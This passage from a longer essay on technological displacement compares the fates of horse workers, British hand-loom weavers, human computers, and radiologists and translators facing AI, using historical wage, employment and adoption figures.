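The people who worked with horses had options that the animals lacked, though some had better options than others. When a teamster's employer replaced his wagon with a truck, someone still had to drive the goods. The teamster could learn to drive the truck, although his knowledge of horses lost its value. A groom had less to carry over, because his work depended on horses. A farrier's work, shoeing horses, also depended on them, but he could use his metalworking skills elsewhere.

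People who worked with horses in towns had little time to adjust. The number of horses and mules off farms fell by 89 per cent between 1910 and 1925. If one worker in forty retired each year, retirement would have reduced their number by less than two-fifths in that time.

The time spent looking after horses on farms fell from 792 million hours in 1944 to 109 million in 1960, according to official estimates that Olmstead and Rhode cite. The time spent maintaining tractors and related equipment rose by about 100 million hours, which replaced about one-seventh of the hours lost. Many of the lost hours were probably chores that farmers did themselves, and few farmers would have missed them.

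Farming as a whole lost much more work. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had replaced the labour of about 1.7 million workers, or 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. They also estimate that without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms.

White reports that many people who left farming after the Second World War moved to cities and worked in manufacturing or services, while others stayed in the countryside and found work off the farm. He estimates that the United States would have been almost 10 per cent poorer in 1955 without tractors, but he writes of the sadness of families who gave up their farms. Most of those who left farming could find other work because tractors could not do the job of a machinist or a clerk.

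## Hand-loom weavers in Britain

Britain's cotton hand weavers lost their trade to a machine that made the same cloth, while customers kept buying more of it. Their case is closer to the farm horse's than to the buggy-whip maker's, although weavers, unlike horses, could petition Parliament, riot or look for other work. Their trade was younger than its reputation suggests. In *The labour force*, the historian Duncan Bythell (1969) points out that cotton hand weavers did not exist as a body before the 1770s and had effectively vanished by the late 1840s.

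### How spinning machines made weavers prosperous

A spinner twists raw cotton into yarn, and a weaver turns the yarn into cloth on a loom. Until the 1770s, English spinners struggled to make cotton yarn strong enough for the warp, the lengthwise threads, so weavers usually combined cotton with linen. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, the water-frame, solved this problem, and other machines reduced the labour of spinning. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's "mule" of 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795.

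Spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, but hand weavers still had to make it into cloth. The machines were a substitute for hand spinners and a complement to weavers. *Lancashire Cotton Industry* (Chapman, 1904) quotes the manufacturer William Radcliffe, who remembered people turning barns and cart-houses into loom-shops. Around 1793, weavers of muslin, a fine cotton cloth, wore top boots and ruffled shirts to deliver their work. Weaving paid so well that farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers, according to William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*.

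Hand spinners, most of them women, lost their trade to the machines behind this boom. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, suggest that their fate was perhaps even more brutal than the weavers', though historians long overlooked it. Many former spinners took up weaving, and riots against spinning machines stopped after 1779. This encouraged economists, at first including David Ricardo, to expect that other machines would also do workers little harm.

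### Pay fell first, then numbers

The power loom mechanised weaving, as the earlier machines had mechanised spinning. The table combines employment and earnings figures that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910 with counts of power looms from parliamentary reports. Acemoglu and Johnson use Wood's figures, and note that Robert Allen's 2018 work had already made good use of most of their sources. A pound was worth 20 shillings (s), and a shilling was worth 12 pence (d).

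| | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Hand weaver's weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | | |
| 1806 | 184,000 | very few | 20s 0d |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 55,500 (1829) | 6s 3d |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 116,801 | |
| 1850 | 40,000 | | |
| 1862 | 3,000 | | |

The earnings figures are less certain than they look. Employers paid by the piece, and Bythell warns in *Wages* that output varied enormously between weavers. He also quotes an official investigator, William Hickson, who suspected weavers of hiding other income to strengthen their case for help.

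Still, the evidence for a collapse is strong. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much food a weaver's weekly pay would buy if it were divided equally between flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The amount fell from 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 to 83 pounds in 1832–34. Chapman considers these figures extreme but roughly true of a large part of the trade.

The power loom can't explain the whole collapse, because earnings fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, when there were few power looms. Early models were hardly faster than a hand loom, though by the mid-1820s the best were up to seven and a half times as fast. Even if each power loom in 1820 did the work of three hand looms, power looms would have made only about 15 per cent of the cloth. Chapman concludes that they were not serious competition before 1812 at the earliest, and in many places not until much later.

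Overcrowding explains the early fall in weavers' pay better than the power loom does. The number of hand weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. Chapman also describes small masters who set up on credit, had to sell their cloth every week and would accept almost any price. A diarist in Oldham wrote in 1793 that weavers of fustian, a coarse cloth, could hardly earn enough for necessities. Acemoglu and Johnson put more of the blame on the power loom, but that explanation fits the years after 1820 better than the years before.

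### Why the power loom took so long

Edmund Cartwright invented his power loom in the 1780s and lost a fortune trying to make it profitable. The operator had to keep stopping it to dress the warp, which meant treating the threads to withstand the strain. In 1803 and 1804, Radcliffe and his partner patented a way to dress the warp before weaving began. But early power looms also kept running after a thread broke, and as late as 1819 one writer on the trade doubted that the labour they saved was worth the cost of power and machinery.

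Falling pay gave hand weavers some protection from being replaced by machines. Cunningham notes that those who made low-grade cloth worked so cheaply that a machine would have saved their employers hardly anything. Cheap horses and feed later delayed the adoption of tractors in the same way.

Power looms took over plain cloth first and were only beginning to take over the finest muslins in the 1830s. In 1834, Bolton still had 7,000 to 8,000 hand-loom weavers, while only 733 people worked its 1,466 power looms.

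### How expert was the work?

Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one place and say elsewhere that the trade generally required little skill. Each description fits some weavers. People could learn coarse, plain weaving quickly, so most of it was not expert labour. Fine muslins and fancy, patterned cloth were harder to make.

A royal commission that investigated the trade from 1837 divided the work into four classes: work that needed neither strength nor skill, work that needed only skill, work that needed only strength, and work that needed both or unusual skill. Weavers in the last class still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst-paid sometimes earned only 5 or 6.

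Skill protected some hand-loom weavers for a time. According to Cunningham, it was doubtful in 1840 whether machines could ever weave fancy fabrics, which sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion. But by 1862 only about 3,000 cotton hand weavers remained, which means few fancy weavers can have kept their work for another generation.

Plain weavers are therefore an imperfect guide for radiologists or mathematicians, whose long training keeps most newcomers out. AI could weaken that protection by letting people with less training do the same work. Pay might then fall even as employment grew, as happened to the inventory clerks Autor and Thompson studied.

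### Why weavers stayed

By 1820 a cotton factory worker earned about a quarter more than a hand weaver, yet the number of hand weavers stayed at 240,000 for another decade. The historian David Landes attributes this to the obstinacy of men who valued their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that as part of the explanation but stress that there were few other jobs. Cotton factories added only 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820.

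Male hand-loom weavers had particular difficulty getting factory work. The first power-loom weavers were nearly all women, helped by children, and in 1824 the only men usually employed in power-loom factories were the dressers. An older man's experience at a hand loom was worth little to an employer who could hire cheaper workers and teach them to tend a machine.

Weaving at home also used the whole family's labour. Young children wound bobbins, older ones checked the cloth for faults, and wives wove between household chores. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 shillings in 1833. After loom repairs, rent and similar costs, the 1833 family had 7s 9d left for food, clothing and everything else. If the father took a factory job, the family might lose much of what the others earned, as well as control over its hours and the chance to eat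 together.

Poverty made it harder for weavers to switch to other work. Chapman reports that some couldn't spare a few days to learn new work, or the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom. That was more than three weeks' earnings in 1830. Others owed their employers money. Even so, whole villages switched to linen.

Poor relief topped up low wages, and Cunningham writes that the power loom forced growing numbers of weavers to rely on this relief. Relief kept families fed, but it probably also helped weavers stay in a trade that no longer supported them.

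Meanwhile, newcomers kept entering the trade. People who failed at finer work turned to coarse weaving, while the most alert weavers left for other jobs. Average earnings may therefore have fallen partly because the mix of workers changed.

A weaver who already owned a loom had a reason to keep using it, like the owner of a grown horse. Weaving families also needed their children's help to get by, so they kept training them as weavers, though the trade already had too many.

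### What the weavers asked of Parliament

Weavers repeatedly asked for a legal minimum wage. Some employers wanted one too, presumably because it would stop competitors from undercutting them. Cunningham quotes a witness in 1808 who said the smaller manufacturers in his town had generally petitioned for it. Parliament had become less sympathetic to the idea since 1795, when a minimum-wage bill passed its second reading unopposed.

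In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, described the move to power looms as gradual but certain. It proposed helping weavers to emigrate if they also farmed small plots, since they could make a living from undeveloped land.

Two more committees heard evidence in 1834 and 1835. John Maxwell then told the House of Commons that the matter involved "almost the existence of a million of people", according to Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*. John Fielden, a manufacturer and MP, proposed a minimum-wage bill in 1835, but it had no chance against supporters of free markets. Hansard records a December 1837 motion for Parliament either to raise weavers' wages by law to a comfortable level or to cut taxes on necessities.

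The royal commission, chaired by the economist Nassau Senior, rejected wage-fixing in its final report of 1841 because it thought too many weavers were competing for too little work. One commissioner, quoted by Cunningham, wrote that the weaver's best friends would help him "transfer his labour to other channels of industry". Hickson, a commission member, also called for national education and repeal of the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. Cheaper bread would have made low wages go further, and schooling could have helped weavers' children enter other trades.

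The case against a minimum wage was reasonable, because a minimum wage would have made hand-woven cloth more expensive and given manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. Cunningham agreed that the state should not intervene, because the trade was already doomed. That is an argument against preserving the trade, but it doesn't rule out a pension for a weaver of sixty, since advice to change trades was more useful to the young.

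### Weavers and Luddites

Many of the Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, belonged to trades other than weaving, though people often confuse them with the weavers. Those in the Midlands were mainly framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated frames. The basic design of the frame was more than two centuries old, and the knitters objected mostly to employers who cut pay and sold badly made stockings.

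In Yorkshire many were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears. Croppers were highly skilled and well paid, and a shearing frame could do their job, so they are a better example of displaced experts than plain weavers.

Some weavers took part in Luddite attacks on power-loom mills in Lancashire and Cheshire in 1812. Lancashire weavers also broke machines for three days in the power-loom riots of April 1826, a decade after the Luddites.

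### The comparison with AI

The power loom spread slowly. The number of hand weavers did not fall below 240,000 until after 1831, more than forty years after the loom was invented. Manufacturers had to build every loom, find room for it and supply it with power. AI also needs chips and electricity, but a company can give the same model to thousands of customers at once. Claude, for example, took over most of Andy Jones's question-answering within months.

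The number of hand weavers fell by 44 per cent between 1831 and 1839, whereas retirement alone would have reduced it by only about 20 per cent. Pay fell well before employment did. In 1820 there were more hand weavers than ever before, but they had already lost over half their earnings.

Hand-loom weaving declined despite strong demand for cloth. Britain's imports of raw cotton rose by 85 per cent between 1821 and 1831. The cotton industry employed 366,000 people in factories and hand weaving in 1820 and 371,000 in 1850, although the total rose and fell in between. Hand weavers made up about two-thirds of these workers in 1820 and about one-ninth in 1850.

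Many of those who gained from cheaper cloth lived abroad. Cotton goods made up 42 per cent of British exports by value in 1814–16, up from 6 per cent thirty years earlier. Successful factory owners made huge profits, but Acemoglu and Johnson find that their workers' wages, adjusted for prices, hardly rose between 1820 and about 1850. Cheap cloth did little for a poor weaver, who spent most of his money on food. Buyers and owners may have gained enough to compensate the weavers in full, but the weavers received little beyond poor relief and charity.

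Economists disagree about how much British workers in general gained. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, while Allen puts the rise at 25 per cent. Much of the difference comes from bread prices, which Clark infers from wheat prices and Allen takes from records of what bakers charged. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's figures, but the collapse in weavers' pay appears with either set of prices.

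The weavers also had little political power. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, so their defeat is weak evidence of what displaced workers could win in a modern democracy. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers began to share in the gains after about 1850, as railways and heavy industry created new tasks and as unions and voting rights spread. They want companies to design AI that gives workers better information and new tasks instead of replacing them. That could help as long as people can do some of the new tasks better or more cheaply than AI, just as railway workers could do things that no machine could in 1850.

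## Human computers: an earlier displacement inside research

Until about 1945, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. Computers worked for astronomers, engineers and makers of mathematical tables. Electronic machines eventually took over their work and came to be called computers too. Unlike weavers, human computers did one step in a longer process, and the number of scientists grew once that step was cheap. Some people therefore expect AI to be good for researchers.

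From 1767, human computers worked on the Nautical Almanac, a book of astronomical data for navigators, by following written instructions and filling in blanks, according to Times Higher Education's *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?*. Others later calculated for surveyors, insurers and artillery officers. David Grier's history of them, *When Computers Were Human* (Princeton University Press), describes them as workers who hoped that calculating would make them part of the scientific community.

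### Making a table by differences

Before electronic machines, people who needed a logarithm or a sine usually looked it up in a printed table. The method of differences let table makers produce most entries by addition alone. It is easiest to see with cubes, where each difference is a number minus the one above it:

| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
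| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | 216 | 91 | 30 | 6 |

The third difference is always 6. To get the last row from the one before it, a computer adds 24 + 6 = 30, then 61 + 30 = 91, then 125 + 91 = 216. He doesn't need to know what a cube is. With logarithms, no difference is exactly constant, but over a short stretch one of the higher differences changes so little that he can treat it as constant. After that, somebody who understands the mathematics has to supply a new starting row.

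In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony told the French Academy of Sciences in 1824 how he had organised the calculation of mathematical tables in the 1790s. He took the idea from Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators used them to work out the top line of each 100-line sheet. Seventy or eighty others, who needed to know only addition and subtraction, filled in the remaining 99 lines. They did every calculation twice, and de Prony had prepared further checks in advance. He noticed that the workers with the most limited intelligence made the fewest mistakes.

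Each of these workers did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. A sheet of 100 logarithms with five columns of differences needed about five additions a line, or 495 in all. This was roughly half a day's work, so calculating the sheet twice took a full day.

The finished tables contained about 2.3 million numbers. At de Prony's rate, calculating them all twice would have taken one person about 4,800 working days, so seventy people could have finished in about ten weeks. He says the job took nearly two years. Pay lists from late 1795 show only 18 computers and checkers, so he probably remembered his workforce as larger than it was.

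### The Mathematical Tables Project

The largest computing organisation of its day began in New York in 1938 as unemployment relief, funded by the Works Progress Administration, an American agency that created jobs during the Depression. According to MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, it grew to 450 human computers and 12 mathematicians. NIST's *Prehistory* explains that most of the computers only added, and one or two did division. The computers didn't understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall told them to hand any sheet that mixed the colours to another group.

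Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics, designed the calculations. She had also spent 14 years in office jobs, and Rankin, in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, thinks this experience helped her organise the work. Blanch broke each problem into small steps on worksheets, which let the computers check one another's work before supervisors checked all of it.

The Project's table of natural logarithms, published in 1941, shows how little of such a job required a mathematician. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, describes the method. The planners started from a table that Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, had calculated by 1778. If a number was the product of two smaller ones, its logarithm was the sum of theirs. For a prime number n above 10,009, they used:

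ln n ≈ ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1)

To find the logarithm of 10,037, which is prime, the computers could start with its neighbours, 10,036 = 2 × 2 × 13 × 193 and 10,038 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 239. They could get the logarithms of both by adding entries in Wolfram's table, then average the two and add a small correction, 1/201,482,737.

They worked to 20 decimal places and published 16. To find mistakes, they checked the differences between neighbouring entries, where a wrong digit breaks the smooth pattern. They also added entries in groups of ten and compared most of the sums with a British table. They found no errors in either table, but found 13 in Wolfram's, mostly misprints.

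The Project was in no hurry, because it existed partly to keep people occupied. Many of its workers had polio, tuberculosis or other illnesses. Blanch's colleague Ida Rhodes, a mathematician who was also a nurse, spent much of her day looking after them. Rhodes thought the confidence and team spirit the workers gained mattered as much as the tables. A machine doing the additions would not have provided that benefit.

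### Computers at Langley

Many other computers were far better educated. Langley was the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) reports that Langley's computing pool began with five women in 1935 and had trained about 400 by 1946. Most had degrees in mathematics or other sciences. They read pressure measurements from films of wind-tunnel tests, did the calculations, plotted the results and checked them before returning them to the engineers.

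Engineers had done these calculations themselves before women computers took over the work. According to a 1942 memorandum quoted in *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999), the engineers admitted that the women were faster and more accurate. The engineers also felt that repetitive calculation wasted their training, although many of the women had similar training.

NACA classed computers as "subprofessional" and paid a junior computer $1,440 a year. It often hired men with similar qualifications as junior engineers, starting at $2,600. The job still paid much better than most work open to women. One computer had earned $550 a year as a teacher.

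The women also received little credit, though McLennan and Gainer found that a number of them coauthored reports with engineers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) therefore goes too far in claiming that their names never appeared on reports. Langley computers also devised their own methods, so the best of them did some of the planning as well as the calculations.

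### Where the computers went

About 200 women calculated the paths of shells and rockets for the US Army during the Second World War. In 1945 Herman Goldstine, an army officer, chose six of the best to program ENIAC, the electronic machine that would replace them. The six learned how it worked from wiring diagrams, and one, Betty Jean Jennings, recalled that they could trace a fault almost to a single vacuum tube. Light therefore rejects the idea that the machine made their work less skilled. But the six were only 3 per cent of the group, so their success is weak evidence about the rest.

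Women got these jobs partly because the men in charge underrated programming. They saw it as clerical work, and both computing and operating office machines were already women's jobs. Goldstine later said that programming became the new bottleneck once engineers had worked out how to build the hardware. The machine made programming, a related skill, more valuable, but men got much of the benefit because it had become a man's job by the time its status rose.

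The Mathematical Tables Project lost many of its workers when its relief funding ended in 1943, before electronic computers threatened their jobs. It survived on military work until 1948, when some of its staff moved to a government computing laboratory in Washington. Blanch went to lead a computing office in Los Angeles and later worked for the Air Force, but her career is a poor guide to what happened to workers who could only add.

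Unlike other human computers, makers of mathematical tables also faced the risk that people would have less need for their product. A printed table was a complement to hand calculation, as the whip was to the horse. Once a machine could work out a logarithm whenever somebody needed one, there was less reason to print tables of them. The army's computers, by contrast, lost their work to a machine that produced the same firing tables.

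At Langley the change was slower. NACA acquired an electronic computer in 1947, and Sara Bullock headed the group that programmed it. Other human computers added programming to their duties. According to the Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier's book, IBM first sold its Model 701 in 1952, and machines did nearly all calculation by the 1960s. Yet Langley hired Christine Darden as a computer in 1967. She had studied programming at university, and after five years without promotion she moved into research on sonic booms. She later earned a doctorate and became an engineer.

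Black women at Langley faced further barriers. NACA began hiring them in the 1940s but put them in a separate section, the West Area Computers. One woman hired for the chemistry division ended up in West Area because the division didn't employ Black people in her post. Katherine Johnson joined the section in 1953, moved to flight research within weeks and later calculated trajectories for the first American astronauts.

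NACA closed the West Area section on 5 May 1958. *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson* (Thompson, 1958) lists new posts for the section's ten remaining members. Nine went to research groups, most of them working on wind tunnels or aerodynamics, and Dorothy Vaughan went to the Analytical Computing Branch. None lost her job that day, but the memo doesn't give their new duties or pay. Electronic machines may not have been the only reason for the closure, because Langley's computing sections had been gradually integrating.

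Langley's computers had better chances than the Project's adders. They understood the research, and their employer was growing and had other work for them. Even so, McLennan and Gainer stress that women had to seek their own opportunities for promotion.

### Why cheap calculation meant more scientists

Some invented numbers show why engineers gained from a machine that replaced computers. Suppose that a wind-tunnel study takes 10 days of an engineer's time at $10 a day and 30 days of a computer's time at $5 a day, so it costs $250. If a machine does the calculations for almost nothing, the cost falls to $100. Starting from 100 studies:

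| | Studies | Engineers' days | Computers' days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| After, at an elasticity of 0.5 | 158 | 1,580 | 0 |
| After, at an elasticity of 2 | 625 | 6,250 | 0 |

Each study still needs 10 days of an engineer's time, so any increase in the number of studies creates more work for engineers. Unlike in Bessen's formula, this is true even when demand is inelastic. Total human work in the example falls from 4,000 days to 1,580 when demand is inelastic and rises to 6,250 when it is elastic.

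Scientific American's opinion piece *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* points out that every increase in computing power has made more problems solvable, and that people had to work out how to program the machines to solve them. It says that NASA now has far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had human computers in the 1960s, and concludes that jobs "multiplied".

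That is good evidence that mathematical work grew, but it doesn't show that the displaced human computers got the new jobs. It also doesn't show how much of the growth came from cheaper calculation, since NASA took on new projects too.

The piece also argues that some problems are provably so hard that computers will always struggle with them, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs for now. This argument is weak because there's no good reason to think people can escape those limits, and mathematicians will probably struggle with the same problems.

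### Will AI have the same effect?

Klowden and Tao (2026) argue in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that earlier tools, including computers for scientific calculation, mostly changed "secondary aspects" of research, such as how people communicate results. They say AI differs because it can produce much of the result itself, including a proof or a theory.

Calculation was an important part of research. Langley's engineers couldn't have learned much from a wind-tunnel test without it, and they had once spent much of their time doing it themselves. But scientists usually still chose the question, devised the theory and decided what the answer meant, whether the calculations were done by human computers or by the machines that replaced them. This work became more valuable as calculation became cheap.

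In the wind-tunnel example, the result changes if AI also takes over nine of the engineer's ten days. The cost of a study falls from $100 to $10, but each study needs only a tenth as much of an engineer's time. At an elasticity of 0.5, about 3.2 times as many studies are done and engineers have 68 per cent less work. Like the workers in Bessen's formula, they gain only if the elasticity is above one. If AI does the tenth day too, engineers have no work at any elasticity.

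In March 2026, Klowden and Tao thought deep conjectures were still out of reach for AI working alone, but AI systems proved some long-standing ones later that year. So we can no longer assume that proving theorems will remain human work.

The precedent still applies where AI does only part of a project. Mathematicians adapted when computers began to check the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map. They learned to separate the computer's part from the conceptual argument and to publish code that others could run again. Klowden and Tao expect AI to take over other tedious calculations and the routine steps that authors now leave to the reader. They also consider it relatively safe to have AI look for errors in people's work. Mathematicians who use AI in these ways are in a similar position to the Langley engineers, who gave their calculations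 to human computers.

Klowden and Tao expect more mathematicians to specialise, for instance in directing AI assistants or proposing new questions. They think motivation and the choice of strategy are harder to automate than proof, because a machine can't easily check whether it has done them well and mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts. This argument is reasonable given how AI learns today, but AI could still take over these tasks within a mathematician's career.

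The programming that ENIAC's programmers took up remained human work for decades after machines took over calculation, long enough for people to build careers in it. AI tools now write code as well, so a mathematician who gives up proving theorems to direct AI systems might have to change jobs again within a few years.

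## Radiologists and translators: two expert occupations under AI

Automating calculation helped Langley's engineers because calculating was only part of their job. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, have so far been in a similar position. Translators are more like the human computers, because AI can now do most of what customers paid them for. People expected both occupations to shrink, but by 2026 only translators were clearly losing work.

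### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff. According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he thought it obvious that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most.

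The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton and didn't object. The argument seemed compelling at the time because success at recognising images had set off the boom in AI. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training. Even if the prediction had come true on time, the advice would have followed only if radiologists did little besides reading images.

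The advice was also risky because doctors take so long to train. One doctor who wrote in The New Republic in 2024 was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke, and was still only in the second year of hospital training when the article appeared. If students had followed the advice and the forecast had proved wrong, hospitals would have needed years to replace the missing radiologists.

Hinton revised his view in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he admitted speaking too broadly and said he had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, which would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" and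 more accurate.

### Radiologists in 2025 and 2026

The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists that year, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The clinic may not be typical, but the American College of Radiology also expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26 per cent over 30 years, or only about 0.8 per cent a year. This forecast does not cover how many radiologists hospitals will want.

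*Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a continuing shortage of radiologists and a rapid rise in the number of scans. Siddiqui has ties to a company that sells AI for medical imaging, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but radiologists' high pay is consistent with his account.

The shortage of imaging technologists is weaker evidence against Hinton than it looks, though it is widely used. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners, but Hinton's forecast was about interpreting the results, which radiologists do. The two jobs are complements, so a shortage of technologists could even leave radiologists with fewer images to read.

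Radiologists use AI. According to Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, it can detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Some systems also draft an interpretation or suggest a diagnosis. Wu points out that earlier inventions such as CT and MRI mostly gave radiologists more to look at, whereas AI has begun to interpret scans.

It is less clear how much time these tools save. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which findings are real. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that new "AI-native" practices claim to work more efficiently and sometimes to diagnose better.

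If AI has saved radiologists little time so far, the growth in their numbers doesn't show that the profession can withstand a machine that saves them a lot.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Autor and Thompson note that radiologists also consult with patients, coordinate with other doctors, manage staff and document findings. Some also perform procedures, such as guiding a needle or tube through the body using live images.

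Half of radiologists did no procedures of this kind in 2023, up from one-third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Those in that half who spend most of the day reading scans would have much less work if AI took over the reading.

The growing number of scans has also supported employment. If AI let each radiologist read 20 per cent more scans while the number of scans grew by 40 per cent, hospitals would need about 17 per cent more radiologists (1.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.17). In Bessen's history, people bought more cloth because it became cheaper, but doctors order scans mainly for medical reasons, and the cost of reading one probably has little influence on them. Demand for scans could therefore level off while AI continues to improve.

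Law and insurance give radiologists further protection. In the United States, a licensed doctor ordinarily has to sign the report on a scan, and insurers pay for that doctor's interpretation. If the doctor misses a tumour, the patient can sue. A hospital that let software report on its own would need somebody else to accept that liability. More generally, *AI and jobs* (2025) points out that the expertise a job requires depends on regulation, such as occupational licensing, as well as on technology.

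Eye care suggests that these protections can hold even when AI is better at the central task. The newsletter imagic reports that AI already reads eye scans better than people do, yet the eye-care workforce is still growing. But eye doctors also treat and operate on patients, so they depend less on reading images than many radiologists do.

### Google Translate and translators' jobs

The best evidence on translators comes from *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), a study of how US translators fared after Google released its translation service as a phone app in 2010.

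Researchers compared 695 local labour markets, matching the number of translators employed in each with local interest in Google Translate. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used the app more, as would be expected if it took work from translators. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a small increase in use was associated with 0.71 per cent lower growth in translator jobs. It puts the total effect at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs than expected.

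Simply comparing places could mislead, because a city with many recent immigrants, for example, might have both more Google Translate users and an unusual market for translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, checking for an effect where none should exist, and report that both methods supported the result.

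The estimate is uncertain, partly because interest in Google Translate is only a rough measure of how much paid work it replaces. Translators can also work remotely, so a company in Chicago that starts using the app may take work from a translator in Denver. A comparison of local markets would miss that loss. The 28,000 figure counts jobs that employers would otherwise have created, not dismissals, so it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the app.

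The app also reduced demand for language skills in other occupations, and did so for every language studied, including Spanish, Chinese and German. An employer who once wanted a sales assistant with some French could rely on the phone app instead.

In 2023 Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* reported that translation apps had not reduced the number of job advertisements for language professionals. This is compatible with Frey and Llanos-Paredes's findings, because the number could have grown more without the apps. Job advertisements also leave out freelance work, which customers often arrange without advertising.

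The decline has since become clearer. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), the number of American translators has fallen markedly in five years. Their share of all employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently lower than typical pay across the economy.

### From translating to correcting

People want more translation than ever. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month. Matching that would take 20 million human translators, each translating 2,500 words a day, 20 days a month. But most of this demand exists only because machine translation is free to users, so it creates no work for people.

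Much of the paid work that remains is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (Hult, January 2026) cites a report that post-editing pays 50 to 70 per cent of what human translation used to. The same report gives typical rates of 5 to 15 cents a word for post-editing and 15 to 30 cents for human translation. By those rates, post-editing pays only 33 per cent as much at the low end and 50 per cent at the high end, so the figures don't quite agree and are only a rough guide.

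A lower rate need not mean a lower income if the translator works faster. The Japanese freelance translator Yukari Asano (2026), in *AIを使って安く大量に訳す。それが翻訳者の生き残る道なのでしょうか？*, considers a translator who goes from 2,500 words a day to 5,000 while the rate falls by 30 per cent, which raises income by 40 per cent. The table extends her example to other rates and speeds, with the old income set at 100.

| Rate per word | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
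|---|---|---|
| 70% of the old rate | 105 | 140 |
| 50% | 75 | 100 |
| One-third | 50 | 67 |

Even the better outcomes depend on finding enough work. Asano read that speakers at a Japanese translation conference recommended accepting low rates and using AI to handle large volumes. She didn't hear the talks herself, but she doubts the strategy because other translators, agencies and customers can use the same tools. If all translators double their output and customers commission the same number of words, there is only enough work for half of the translators.

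Post-editing can be difficult. Colliander reports experts' warnings that errors become harder to spot as machine translations sound more natural. An editor who is alerted by clumsy wording may still miss a wrong drug dose in a fluent sentence. Customers who can't read both languages are unlikely to notice the skill involved and may think the machine's text needs only a quick check.

### Autor and Thompson's evidence

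Autor and Thompson's work on expertise helps explain why the two occupations have fared so differently. As with the two kinds of clerk, automating an occupation's simpler tasks tends to raise pay and reduce employment, while automating its expert tasks does the reverse. The theory depends on each worker having to do all the tasks that machines don't.

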